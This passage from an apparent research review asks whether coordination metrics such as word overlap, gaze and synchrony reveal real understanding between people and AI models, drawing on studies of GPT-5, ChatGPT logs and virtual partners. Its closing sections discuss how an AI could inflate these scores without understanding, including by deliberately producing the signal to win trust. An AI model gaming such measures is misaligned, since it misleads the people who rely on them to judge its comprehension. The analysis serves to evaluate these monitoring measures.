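Length therefore accounts for most of the near-100% score. A score that high also leaves almost no room for real pairs to beat pseudo-pairs, even if the real pairs did develop some wording of their own. When Wang and colleagues measured how much shared material the models used, instead of whether they used any, real pairs scored slightly higher in the middle of the game.

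The models also had less opportunity to develop partner-specific expressions. A session ended as soon as a director revealed the code that identified a figure, so the GPT-5 pairs referred to each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for the human pairs. The result shows that near-perfect overlap between two models is not evidence that they have formed such expressions, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5 can't form them.

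Overlap didn't track success in this game either. GPT-5 pairs found the right figure in 95% of rounds, but their failures were concentrated late in the game, when they had the most shared history. Their descriptions shrank to about 90% of their original length, compared with about 30% for the human pairs.

*TRACE* (2026) reports that Zhao and Conwell tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on a tangram task. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but the AI pairs didn't form comparable conventions.

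### Who adapts to whom

Most people talk to language models without any tangrams, and there are now large collections of such conversations. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed up to 5,000 ChatGPT conversations in each of eight languages. They date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The measure compares how often a reply contains some feature, such as a negation or a particular noun, when the previous message had it with how often replies contain it in general:

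$$\text{Conv} = P(\text{feature in reply} \mid \text{feature in message}) - P(\text{feature in reply})$$

A score of 0 means the previous message made no difference. In English, ChatGPT scored 0.44 on nouns and its users scored 0.14. In two collections of conversations between people, the scores were between 0.10 and 0.13. For function words such as pronouns and prepositions, ChatGPT scored 0.07, its users 0.035, and people talking to each other between 0.02 and 0.04. ChatGPT adapted more than its users in all eight languages.

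Blevins takes this to mean that models adapt to users far more than people adapt to anyone, while people treat a model much as they would another person. The noun figure should be read with some caution because the formula doesn't control for topic. Function words depend less on topic, so their twofold difference is better evidence of a real asymmetry.

The scores also showed no consistent trend over the course of conversations with ChatGPT or, for function words, conversations between people. If the scores reflected growing common ground, one would expect them to rise.

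The results for sentence structure are different. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, measured the complexity of each partner's sentences, for instance by how deeply phrases were nested. In several collections of human conversation, the partners' sentences became more similar in complexity over time. In chats between people and language models, no single measure showed significant convergence, although a method that compares all the measures together did find a distinct pattern.

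A classifier based on these measures could identify conversations involving a language model with 96% accuracy. That accuracy may be partly due to the human conversations being transcribed speech while the chats were typed. Still, the result is another reason not to apply normal values from human pairs to a person and an AI.

If one partner adapts a lot, the other may stop trying to adapt. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, had 20 people play a game in which two players each write down a word at the same time, see both words, and try again, without reusing a word, until they write the same one. Successful games took 6.4 rounds on average with another person and 8.4 with GPT-4o. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of partner.

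People chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when playing with GPT-4o than when playing with a person. It made no difference whether the screen said their partner was a person or an AI, so they were probably reacting to how GPT-4o played. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o moved further towards the other player's word than a person would, and that people responded by staying near their own word and letting GPT-4o move towards it.

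In this game, two players who both move all the way to the other's last idea swap positions instead of agreeing. To meet, each has to predict how far the other will move. The AI can therefore have a high accommodation score even when the players take longer to agree.

In joint tasks, the asymmetry can reverse. Zeng and colleagues summarise a puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues in which people were more likely to adopt GPT-4.1's expressions than GPT-4.1 was to adopt theirs. This is consistent with the ChatGPT logs, because a model can repeat the nouns in a question without adopting the name a partner has proposed for a puzzle piece.

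People may adopt an AI's words for reasons other than feeling understood. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) cites an experiment by Pearson and colleagues in which people reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system rather than an advanced one. People also repeat the expressions of children and non-native speakers more than those of native adults. Wu and Cai attribute this to speakers putting more effort into being understood when they doubt their partner's ability. Someone who has given up on being understood in their own words may well switch to the AI's, so overlap would rise as their confidence in the AI fell.

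### Borrowed words from a recording

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, gave 20 teams of three or four people 40 minutes on a video call to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. Every few minutes, an "AI Puzzle Master" gave them a clue. The clues were recordings the researchers had prepared in either a human or a robotic voice, not the output of a language model, and nothing the team said could change them. Half the teams heard helpful clues and the other half heard irrelevant or false ones.

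One team that received false clues called the gems on the chests "diamonds" seven times in the first fifteen minutes. Then the assistant gave a misleading clue that contained the word "gems". The clue confused the team, but in the next few minutes they mentioned the gems eight more times and said "gem" every time. They later suspected that the clues were meant to mislead them, and they never solved the puzzle.

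Riedl and colleagues measured this across teams by calculating how often a team used the assistant's term when it mentioned a thing, before and after the relevant clue. They compared the change with the change for terms the clue hadn't included. For the names of the curses, which were central to the puzzle, use of the assistant's terms rose by about 10 percentage points with helpful clues and about 2 with unhelpful ones, but this difference wasn't significant. For peripheral terms, it rose by about 11 points in teams given unhelpful clues and fell by about 16 in teams given helpful ones.

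The finding on peripheral terms depends largely on one word, "gem", because the assistant never said "symbol", the only other such term the researchers tracked. The other evidence is broader. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, even when its clues were unhelpful. Participants rated the unhelpful assistant as less trustworthy and less intelligent than the helpful one, and 77% of participants across all the teams said the assistant wasn't part of the team.

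The coupling between the people and the recording was one-way, although the recording understood nothing. Any overlap between its words and the team's came only from the people. As Riedl and colleagues acknowledge, they would probably have adapted similarly to a printed instruction sheet.

The number of words a team adopted from the assistant was also a poor indicator of how well its members agreed with each other. Teams that heard unhelpful clues in a robotic voice adopted the fewest of the assistant's central terms, but their members gave the most consistent answers in a survey about the team's strategies. The researchers suggest that a useless and obviously artificial assistant brought the people closer together, though the result could be due to chance because each condition had only five teams.

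In another experiment, they used a real language model and found that people can keep using its words after the conversation ends. Ninety-seven people answered customer complaints with help from GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to be either formal or warm. Each person then discussed the work with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. On average, a participant's utterance contained 3.00 words that GPT-4o had shown them and 2.79 that it had shown someone in the other group. The difference is only about one extra word in every five utterances, but topic can't explain it, because both groups had worked on the same complaints. When two colleagues use the same words, both may have picked them up from the same AI.

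### Where overlap followed success

The table compares trends in the three reference games that reported both overlap and accuracy for AI partners. The measures of overlap differ, so only the directions of the trends are comparable.

| Pair and game | Overlap over the rounds | Accuracy over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Person and GPT-5, tangrams (Jones and colleagues) | Rose a little | Rose, but stayed low |
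| GPT-5.2 directing a person, baskets (Zeng and colleagues) | Fell | Fell by about 15 points a round from 85% |
| Person directing GPT-5.2, baskets (Zeng and colleagues) | Low and level | Lowest at the start and no better later |
| Two GPT-5 models, tangrams (Jones and colleagues) | Rose | Rose to 99% |
| Two GPT-5.2 models, baskets (Zeng and colleagues) | Level at 60% or more | Fell from 92% to 77% |
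| Two GPT-5 models, tangrams (Wang and colleagues) | Near the maximum in most turns | Fell in later rounds |

Overlap and accuracy moved together in all three groups with a person in the pair, but in only one of the three groups of AI pairs. This is encouraging for the third premise, that the link carries over to AI partners, since an observer would normally be watching a person and an AI. But these are group averages, so they don't show that a mixed pair with high overlap made fewer mistakes than one with low overlap, which is what an observer would need to know.

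Accuracy may also vary less with better models, which would leave less for overlap to predict. In the follow-up with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy was high in all four conditions, although the amount of talk and the consistency of the wording varied widely. Newer models have since replaced both, and they may make few of the mistakes that hurt the pairs' performance in the basket task.

The clearest case in the table, GPT-5.2 directing a person, may partly reflect how Zeng and colleagues measured overlap. They compared the descriptions given for the same target basket in successive rounds, so describing the wrong basket could lower both overlap and accuracy. An observer with only the chat log would have compared the misplaced cat description with earlier descriptions of the cat, and could have found plenty of overlap.

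## Detecting a misunderstanding while it happens

Most studies of human pairs asked whether pairs with higher coordination scores did better overall. A measure can predict overall performance fairly well without showing when a particular misunderstanding occurs. If a pair places 11 of 12 baskets correctly, for example, an observer would want to know which basket went wrong while there was still time to fix it. Coco and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing correct and incorrect trials, but the gaze scores of their silent-listener pairs barely differed between the two.

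### Trouble that partners notice and trouble they don't

*Mechanisms of alignment* quotes a conversation in which one speaker mentions an evening class. The second speaker asks "On Mondays?", the first says it's on Wednesdays, and the second repeats "Wednesday" before the conversation moves on. The second speaker had the wrong day in mind, but asking about it let them correct the mistake within a few short turns.

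A coordination measure could register this kind of trouble, because the question and the correction change the rhythm of the conversation. But the score may rise instead of fall, because repeating "Wednesday" increases the overlap between the speakers' words. The pair then looks better aligned while it is sorting out a mistake.

If the second speaker had silently assumed Monday, the first would have gone on to describe the class. The transcript would have been shorter and smoother, with no sign of the misunderstanding until someone turned up on the wrong evening.

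The designers of the Map Task built in traps of this sort. On some maps, the person giving directions has two landmarks with the same name, such as two parked vans, and the follower has only one. The van they share is farther from the route than the one only the giver has, so a follower who hears "the parked van" will naturally head for the wrong one. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) gives a simplified example in which the wording is perfect and the follower acknowledges the instruction on time, but the giver then objects with "No!".

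To find such cases, the researchers had GPT-5 record separately, for about 13,000 mentions of landmarks, which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener understood. Full misunderstandings were rare, but duplicated landmarks, which accounted for about 7% of the mentions, regularly led the speaker and listener to different interpretations. There may have been more misunderstandings than GPT-5 found, because it worked from the transcripts, not from the routes that the followers drew, and could easily have missed any that never came up in conversation.

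*A network analytic approach to gaze coordination during a collaborative task* recorded 13 pairs and found different patterns of gaze coordination in stretches that led to breakdowns and repairs. This suggests that gaze coordination can be a sign of trouble that the partners notice. But a repair happens only after somebody notices a problem, so the finding doesn't show what happens to gaze coordination when a misunderstanding goes unnoticed.

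Cherubini, Nuessli and Dillenbourg (2008), in *Deixis and gaze in collaborative work at a distance*, developed an algorithm to detect misunderstandings between people who work over a shared map. It uses gaze and deixis (expressions such as "here" and "that one"). Gaze may reveal misunderstandings that neither person has noticed, because two people with different vans in mind may look at different places even when their words match. With a language model, however, an observer could track only the person's gaze.

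### What an alarm needs

Wiltshire and colleagues (2022), in *Prospects for Augmenting Team Interactions*, propose measuring coordination as a team works and giving the team feedback that helps it adjust. They draw on research on relationships and psychotherapy as well as on teams. The paper reviews research and proposes a plan but does not test it. They acknowledge that researchers have done little work so far on detecting changes in coordination, which an alarm for misunderstandings would have to do.

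An alarm can use only the recent past, so its designer has to choose how long a window to use. For the slow signal in the discussion of autocorrelation, the typical chance correlation was about 0.2 in a 30-second window. It falls to about 0.1 in a two-minute window, because four times as much data halves the noise.

The longer window is also slower to react. If the score is an average over the window and the alarm goes off when the score is halfway to its new level, a 30-second window detects a sudden drop in coordination after 15 seconds and a two-minute window after a minute. Misunderstandings in chat are harder still to detect, because there may be very little to measure. When GPT-5.2 described the cat basket instead of the bucket, the whole exchange was two messages long.

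Gorman, Hessler and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamical analysis in real time*, used several window sizes at once to avoid having to choose one. They studied a three-person drone team and calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent, which describes how quickly two nearly identical states of a system drift apart. In the middle of a mission, a confederate of the experimenters unexpectedly began demanding information, and the measure detected the disturbance as it occurred. This shows that a disturbance can be detected in real time when it changes how people communicate, but an unnoticed misunderstanding may not change their communication at all.

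The alarm also needs a baseline for each pair. The obvious choice is the pair's earlier behaviour, but this changes as the partners learn. Human pairs in the tangram game wrote much shorter descriptions by the end, so an alarm set to their first round would go off because they had improved. The alarm would also miss a misunderstanding that was present from the start, because it would be part of the baseline.

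Finally, the alarm needs a rule for telling a real change from an ordinary fluctuation. A standard rule from industrial quality control is the cumulative sum:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + d_t - 0.5)$$

Here *d* is how far the latest window's score lies below the pair's baseline, in standard deviations. Small dips cancel out, while a lasting drop raises *S* until it passes a threshold and sets off the alarm. With a threshold of 4 and independent, normally distributed scores, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 340 windows and takes about eight windows to detect a lasting drop of one standard deviation. With two-minute windows, there is about one false alarm in 11 hours of work and a detection delay of about 17 minutes. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms.

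That delay would be far too long for the drone teams that Grimm and colleagues studied. In their first experiment, the staged misunderstandings lasted seven minutes. Entropy, their measure of how varied the team's behaviour was over two minutes, was highest when a teammate, the pilot, failed. Encouragingly, it was lower when a display failed, and it was lowest in routine flight. But the differences between these three conditions explained only about 7% of the variation in entropy left after accounting for other factors, so many routine periods probably looked like failures.

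The experiment also can't provide a false-alarm rate. Grimm and colleagues counted a value as extreme if it lay beyond the 99% confidence interval of the values recorded during that same failure, so that they could time the team's response to every failure. This method wouldn't work for an alarm, because it requires knowing in advance when the failure will start and end. The same calculation would probably also find extreme values in seven uneventful minutes.

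### Why most alarms would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate alarm is usually wrong if misunderstandings are rare. Suppose 5% of episodes contain a misunderstanding, and the alarm catches 70% of them but also goes off in 20% of the other episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, the numbers would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| No misunderstanding | 190 | 760 | 950 |
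| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 alarms are right, or about 16%. In general, for a base rate *b*, a hit rate *h* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}$$

For half the alarms to be right at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to under 4%. Whether it is enough for 16% of alarms to be right depends on what the system does after each one. Asking "do you mean the one with the dark handle?" takes a few seconds, so five unnecessary questions for each useful one might be acceptable before an irreversible step. If each alarm stopped people's work, they would soon ignore a system that was wrong this often.

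The hit rate also does not distinguish misunderstandings the partners notice from those they miss. Suppose the partners notice 35 of the 50 misunderstandings. An alarm that caught all of those and none of the other 15 would have a hit rate of 70%, but it would report only problems the partners were already fixing. Any test of an alarm should therefore give separate hit rates for noticed and unnoticed misunderstandings.

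One remedy is to use the alarm only where misunderstandings are likely. In the Map Task, an observer with both maps could switch it on whenever someone mentioned a duplicated landmark. If, hypothetically, 30% of those mentions led to a misunderstanding, the same alarm would be right 60% of the time. Most of the improvement would come from knowing the maps rather than from measuring coordination.

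### Questions and corrections

Partners' statements about their own understanding are a more direct signal. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied grounding acts, the turns in which people check, confirm or repair understanding. They used WildChat and Bing Chat, two collections of conversations with OpenAI models, and MultiWOZ, a collection in which a hidden person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and its labels matched those of human annotators reasonably well, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false labels) of 0.75.

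In the conversations with models, users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, and users asked follow-up questions 15.6 times as often as models did. The difference in clarification is the weaker evidence, because users and assistants have different jobs, and the hidden human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The difference in follow-up questions is more convincing, because users asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did.

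Models often covered several possible meanings at once instead of asking. In 45% of their turns, they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users then had to correct the model or restate their request, which made up roughly 23% of their turns with models and 7% with human assistants. The tasks differed, which may explain part of this gap.

Early failures predicted later ones. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a failure was 12% at the start, but 30% if the previous turn had also dealt with one. In Bing Chat, the corresponding figures were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, but the figures would look similar if some requests were harder than others. If a fifth of conversations had a 40% chance of failure at every turn and the rest had a 5% chance, the overall rate would be 12%, and the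 rate after an earlier failure would be 28%, even though no failure caused another. An early correction is a useful warning under either explanation, but fixing the first failure would help prevent the next only if one failure makes another more likely.

The researchers also trained a model to forecast the user's next grounding act from the user's message alone, before the assistant had replied. For each kind of act, they measured how often the model ranked a message that led to that act above one that didn't. The average was 0.61, where guessing would score 0.5.

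An alarm that ranked episodes this well would perform much worse than the one in the table. If its scores for episodes with and without a misunderstanding were normally distributed with the same spread, it would catch only a third of misunderstandings at a false-alarm rate of 20%. If 5% of episodes contained a misunderstanding, about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Detection would be easier if the alarm could also use the assistant's reply.

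Shaikh and colleagues used the forecaster to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests, some of which the assistant should answer with a question, such as a piece of code with no instructions. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly proceeded without asking in 96% of the cases where no question was needed, but asked the right kind of question in only 2% of the cases where one was. When the forecaster was used to decide when a small Llama model should ask, the model's overall score reached 54%, against an average of about 23% for the models without the forecaster. However, similar forecasters had also been used to choose the test requests, so part of the gain may reflect overlap in which requests the forecasters classify as needing a question. Newer models may also ask more often.

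A correction has a clear advantage over a coordination score for finding misunderstandings because it identifies what went wrong. But like coordination scores, corrections miss cases where the user doesn't notice that the assistant has misread a request, so a forecaster trained on these logs learns to predict only the failures that people notice. Shaikh and colleagues didn't calculate coordination measures for the same conversations, so their study can't show which signal gives a better or earlier warning.

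### More errors, fewer corrections

A puzzle experiment shows that a lack of corrections can be misleading. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 by chat. The helper saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the worker had to build it from 24 pieces by following the helper's instructions. People played the helper in half the sessions and the worker in the rest. In half the sessions, the helper could see the worker's progress.

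Pairs with this shared view solved significantly more puzzles. The pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words without it as with it (p = 0.65). Human pairs in earlier experiments cited by the researchers communicated more without a shared view, as one would expect if questions had to make up for what the helper couldn't see. When a person was the helper for GPT-4.1, both partners clarified and corrected *less* without the shared view. An observer who took a lack of corrections as a sign of understanding would therefore have favoured the pairs that made more errors.

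The logs contain two possible explanations. In one session without the shared view, the person placed a piece and asked "is that right?". GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next instruction. People who get answers like this may well stop asking. In other cases, the person had no reason to ask, because a wrong piece looks fine to someone who can't see the target.

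Corrections didn't always last, either. One person had GPT-4.1 turn a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees and had to ask for the same turn in the next puzzle. A monitor that treated the misunderstanding as resolved after the first correction would have been wrong.

Poelitz and colleagues also counted how many phrases for puzzle pieces both partners used, a simple measure of alignment. The count fell over successive puzzles in both conditions, but the decline was significant only with the shared view, where pairs did better. So shared vocabulary would have been no better than corrections for identifying the less successful condition. These are averages over groups of only ten people for each combination of role and view. The researchers didn't test whether either signal could be used to detect individual mistakes.

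Letting the helper see the pieces did help. A shared view lets the helper compare the worker's actions directly with the target, which can reveal a misunderstanding that neither partner has noticed. This works only when one of them knows the right answer. If both have misread the same instruction, the board will match what they expect.

### Comparing judgments directly

Instead of looking for traces of a misunderstanding in behaviour, a researcher could ask both partners the same question separately and compare the answers. Li, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TUX*, did something like this with 241 people and 200 AI agents, each with its own invented biography. They placed things on a scale between two opposites, for example bungee jumping between "stressful" and "thrilling". If *h* and *a* are the positions that a person and an agent chose, from 0 to 1, their score over *n* questions is

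$$\text{TUX} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|h_j - a_j|$$

A person who chose 0.9 and an agent that chose 0.6 would score 0.7 on that question. People scored an average of 0.667 with the agent whose personality profile was most like their own, and 0.651 with the agents in general. The difference was statistically reliable but small.

The score is hard to interpret. Two positions picked at random, with every point on the scale equally likely, are a third of the scale apart on average, which also gives 0.667. An agent that always chose the middle would score 0.75 against a person who chose at random in this way. These figures aren't a baseline for the experiment, because people's real choices weren't spread so evenly, but they show how much the score depends on how far people's choices are from the middle. The researchers found that more confident participants tended to give more extreme answers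 and scored lower.

In its present form, TUX can't detect a misunderstanding, because the people and the agents never interacted. They also answered slightly different questions, since the people guessed where a like-minded person would put the pointer and the agents answered for themselves. A disagreement about bungee jumping also isn't a misunderstanding. The experiment included no coordination measure for comparison.

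Asking partners separately could still be useful if the questions were about the work. For example, a person and an AI agent writing a report together could each say which sections are final, without seeing the other's answer. A mismatch would reveal an unnoticed misunderstanding even if their conversation had gone smoothly. Frequent questions would soon tire the person, though not the agent, so an alarm based on coordination might help determine when to ask.

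None of these three studies compared how well its signal and a coordination measure detect misunderstandings. The puzzle task would suit this comparison because its logs contain the messages and the worker's actions, and the researchers know the target. They could mark when the worker placed each wrong piece and check which of the signals (clarifications, corrections, shared phrases or the rhythm of the messages) had changed by then. They would need to report results separately for mistakes the pair later fixed and mistakes they never fixed.

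## Whether an AI could score well without understanding

An AI could get a high coordination score without understanding in three ways. The score could be a by-product of how the model works, for example because language models tend to repeat what is in their context. Training could reward the measure or something close to it. Or the system could deliberately produce the signal in order to be trusted.

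### Simple programs that would score well

A very simple program can get a high score for wording. If it answers every description by sending the same words back, its lexical overlap and Jaccard similarity with its partner's last description are both 1.00, the maximum.

Comparing this echo program with a surrogate baseline makes it look even better. In the earlier red basket example, a person's description overlapped 15 percentage points more with their partner's than with a stranger's. For the echo program, the difference is 55 points. Its description overlaps 100% with its partner's and, because it uses the partner's words, about 45% with a stranger's. The baseline is working correctly, since the program's words do depend on its partner's.

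With one more line of code, a program could imitate a convention. If it directed the basket task by repeating its own last description with one word removed at random, its overlap would stay at 1.00 while its descriptions got shorter, so it would score well even on overlap and length together. But it would eventually remove a word needed to tell two baskets apart.

Gaze is just as easy to imitate. *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (Pfeiffer, Timmermans and colleagues, 2011) used a virtual character that responded in real time to where a participant looked. Its behaviour ranged from mostly looking away to mostly following the participant's gaze. If such a character always followed after 1,650 milliseconds, the delay in Richardson and Dale's experiment, it would match the person's gaze perfectly at that lag, far more closely than any human listener would.

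An avatar could raise its score on some measures by moving stiffly. Shirekar, Pouw and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Quantitative Measures for Multiparty Behavior Evaluation*, turned about 145 half-minute clips of group conversations into moving skeletons, then altered the movements to see how several measures changed. When they damped the gestures, cross-recurrence determinism rose.

Measuring complementary behaviour instead of similarity doesn't solve the problem. In *(Mis)align*, Miao, Dale and Galati (2023) simulated two agents that only produce a number at each step, based on both agents' previous numbers and some random noise. Depending on four settings, the two numbers rise and fall together, move in opposite directions or are unrelated. The simulation has no words, objects or goals, so there is nothing for the agents to understand.

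### A partner made from an equation

The best-studied artificial partner of this kind is based on the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, which describes how two rhythmic movements settle into a common pattern. For two people who each wag a finger, the model is

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = \Delta\omega - a\sin\varphi - 2b\sin 2\varphi$$

Here φ is the relative phase, which is 0 when both fingers bend together (in-phase) and π when one bends as the other straightens (anti-phase). Δω is the difference between the speeds the two people prefer, and *a* and *b* describe how strongly the people influence each other. If both people prefer the same speed, in-phase movement is always stable, but anti-phase movement is stable only if *b* is greater than *a*/4.

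The partners can synchronize even if they prefer slightly different speeds. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and Δω is 0.5, they settle at a relative phase of about 0.1 radians. The partner that prefers the faster speed then stays ahead by less than 2% of a cycle, which almost any measure would score as excellent synchrony.

In *Virtual Partner Interaction (VPI)*, Kelso, de Guzman and colleagues (2009) had ten people move a finger in time with an animated hand on a screen. A computer moved the hand using the model's equation for a single finger, from which researchers can derive the equation for relative phase. In some trials the program responded to the position and speed of the person's finger, and in others it kept its own rhythm. The participants' task was to stay in phase with the hand, but the researchers had set the responsive program to move toward anti-phase.

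At the slower of two speeds, coordination was stable in 75% of trials in which the program ignored the person and 42.5% of trials in which it responded. At the faster speed, it was stable in 2.5% of trials in both conditions. A machine can therefore take part in well-synchronised movement without receiving any information about its partner. In that case the person does all the adapting, but a symmetrical measure credits both partners. The comparison doesn't show that responding makes coordination worse in general, because the responsive program was working against the task.

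People readily see intentions in such a partner. Some participants told Kelso and colleagues that the machine was "messing" with them. In *The Human Dynamic Clamp Reveals the Fronto-Parietal Network Linking Real-Time Social Coordination* (2019), Dumas, Moreau and colleagues told 20 people that another participant would sometimes control the hand. The program always controlled it, but participants judged it to be human 47.3% of the time.

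Participants correctly identified whether the program was cooperating or competing 80.3% of the time. The two behaviours differed only in the sign of one number in the program, so participants were accurate about its behaviour even though there was no intention behind it. Their judgments of whether it was human didn't depend on how stable the coordination was. An observer who relied on a synchrony score could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same partner than one who relied on the participants' impressions.

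Researchers have built similar partners for other tasks. *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization* discusses a virtual partner that adjusts its timing to a person's finger taps. *Design of a Virtual Player for Joint Improvisation with Humans* describes a program for the mirror game, in which two players improvise movements together. Its designers chose a set of coordination metrics and built a mathematical model that reproduced human results on them, so the program was designed to score like a person.

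### Repetition as a by-product

Language models can echo without being programmed to, because copying is part of how they use their context. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) explains one mechanism for this, the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues found in 2022. If a conversation contains the phrase "deep rounded bucket" and the model has just written "rounded" again, the induction head finds the earlier "rounded" and makes the word that followed it, "bucket", more likely to come next. When the researchers removed induction heads from smaller models, the models lost most of their ability to adapt to the context in this way.

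The model's weights don't change when it repeats the name a user gave the basket, though the user may think it has learned the name. That alone doesn't show a lack of understanding, since a model can use its context intelligently without changing its weights. But the copying mechanism by itself doesn't check whether the phrase still fits the basket.

Some real models occasionally behave like the echo program. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) studied small models from five families that sometimes copy the user's prompt, or a long stretch of it, without being asked. The prompts they echoed partly overlapped with their training data, but the researchers attribute the copying mainly to induction heads.

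*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested directly whether hearing a word makes a speech model repeat it. Full-duplex models can listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which hadn't come up before, and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it.

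When these speech models got stuck in a loop, the words they repeated most included "yeah" and "okay". In human pairs, the number of words like "okay" was one of the better predictors of how quickly a pair finished Rothwell and colleagues' task. With a speech model, the same count could go up because the model is stuck in a loop.

Ordinary adaptation of style may have a similar origin. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) suggests that models match their users because they learned to continue complete documents, many of them by a single author, and a good continuation keeps the same style. A model trained this way would adapt without the social reasons that people often have for adapting to each other.

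### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to answer requests rather than just continue text. It could plausibly make models repeat their users more, since people tend to like others who behave as they do and may prefer replies that echo them. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) compared eight Llama and Gemma models with their instruction-tuned versions.

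The data came from 707 short English dialogues in which a model had replaced one of the speakers from the sixth turn onward. Eberstadt broke each turn down into grammatical rules, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun, and checked how many rules from the human turn reappeared in the reply. Eberstadt could then compare each model reply with the original human reply at the same point.

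All eight tuned models reused more of the previous turn's rules than the people did. They also reused more than the untuned versions did, averaging about 22% of the rules compared with 16%. In the full statistical model, tuning multiplied the odds of reusing a given rule by 1.56.

Tuned models also overlapped more with human turns from unrelated conversations, and switching from an unrelated turn to the real one raised their overlap less than it raised that of untuned models. Tuned models' replies also contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match. For the untuned models, doubling the number of different rules in a reply roughly quadrupled the odds that it contained a given rule. Once Eberstadt held the number of different rules constant, tuning lowered the odds of reuse by 40% instead of raising them.

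Most of the increase in the raw score is better explained by fuller replies, but an observer who used only that score would conclude that tuning made the models more responsive to their partners' grammar. The study doesn't identify which part of the training caused the increase, so it isn't evidence that developers reward repetition, even indirectly. The dialogues came from websites for learners of English, and the models' replies were limited to 40 tokens, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary chats.

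### Training for conventions

Researchers have found clearer evidence about optimisation by deliberately changing the reward. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe one of four pictures to a listener. At each turn of a simulated game, the model produced four descriptions of the same picture, and a second model guessed the picture from each one. Training then favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess over longer descriptions and those that led to a wrong guess.

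The researchers also trained versions on only half of this reward. The version they rewarded only for brevity produced short messages, but a listener model's accuracy with photographs fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. An observer who took short messages as a sign of a convention would have rated this version highly. The version they rewarded only for success reused its earlier words and was very accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer over the game.

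With the full reward, the model shortened its messages as people do. In games with human listeners and photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. By the fourth repetition of a picture, people responded to its descriptions 52% faster than to those of a model that didn't adapt. This is good evidence that the short phrases helped the listeners.

The training never compared a description with earlier ones, so it didn't directly reward repetition. The model apparently learned to reuse words because it helped the listener. In this case, consistent wording resulted from successful communication, as people assume when they use coordination metrics.

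Even so, a technical setting can produce the same steadiness. When the researchers had the model always choose the most likely next word, every version repeated the same description of a tangram each time it came up. The descriptions varied only when the researchers added randomness. The repetitive setting had produced the best accuracy in validation games, so verbatim repetition isn't necessarily a bad sign, but we can learn little from it about how the partners settled on a description.

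Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, rewarded something much closer to the signal itself. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters first mention in a long phrase and later in a shorter one. They trained models to prefer the short phrase over repeating the long one in later mentions. This part of the training had no listener and did not check whether anyone had understood.

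They tested the models on a game in which a speaker describes one of four everyday objects without using its name. Without the training, models tended to write longer messages and introduce new words as the game went on. The trained version of Gemma shortened its messages by 26% and the trained version of Llama by 14%. Their wording also became more consistent, and the listener's accuracy rose.

Here the signal and real success improved together, even though training had targeted only the signal. Rewarding brevity alone had ruined Vaduguru and colleagues' model. That probably didn't happen here because the short phrases came from scripts that people had written for an audience to follow, so the models were learning from abbreviations that had presumably worked.

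The trained models became more efficient, but they were about as accurate as the originals. The listener was also a language model, GPT-4o-mini, although it performed about as well as people in a pilot study. Hua and colleagues say that the trained models are not aware of the trade-offs that lead people to form conventions.

Training can also make a signal less informative while making the model better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training, descriptions become short and steady in 60% of the pairs that understand each other and 10% of those that don't. If half of all pairs understand each other, then 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10), or 86%, of the pairs that show the signal understand each other. If training raises the two figures to 95% and 80%, that share falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, barely above the 50% an observer would assume without the signal. An observer would therefore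 have to recalibrate a measure after every major change in training, even a beneficial one.

### Producing the signal in order to be trusted

Intent has the least evidence of the three routes. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to show that a system coordinates more closely *because* doing so makes people trust it, for example by varying whether it has anything to gain from being trusted. None of the language model experiments described so far did this.

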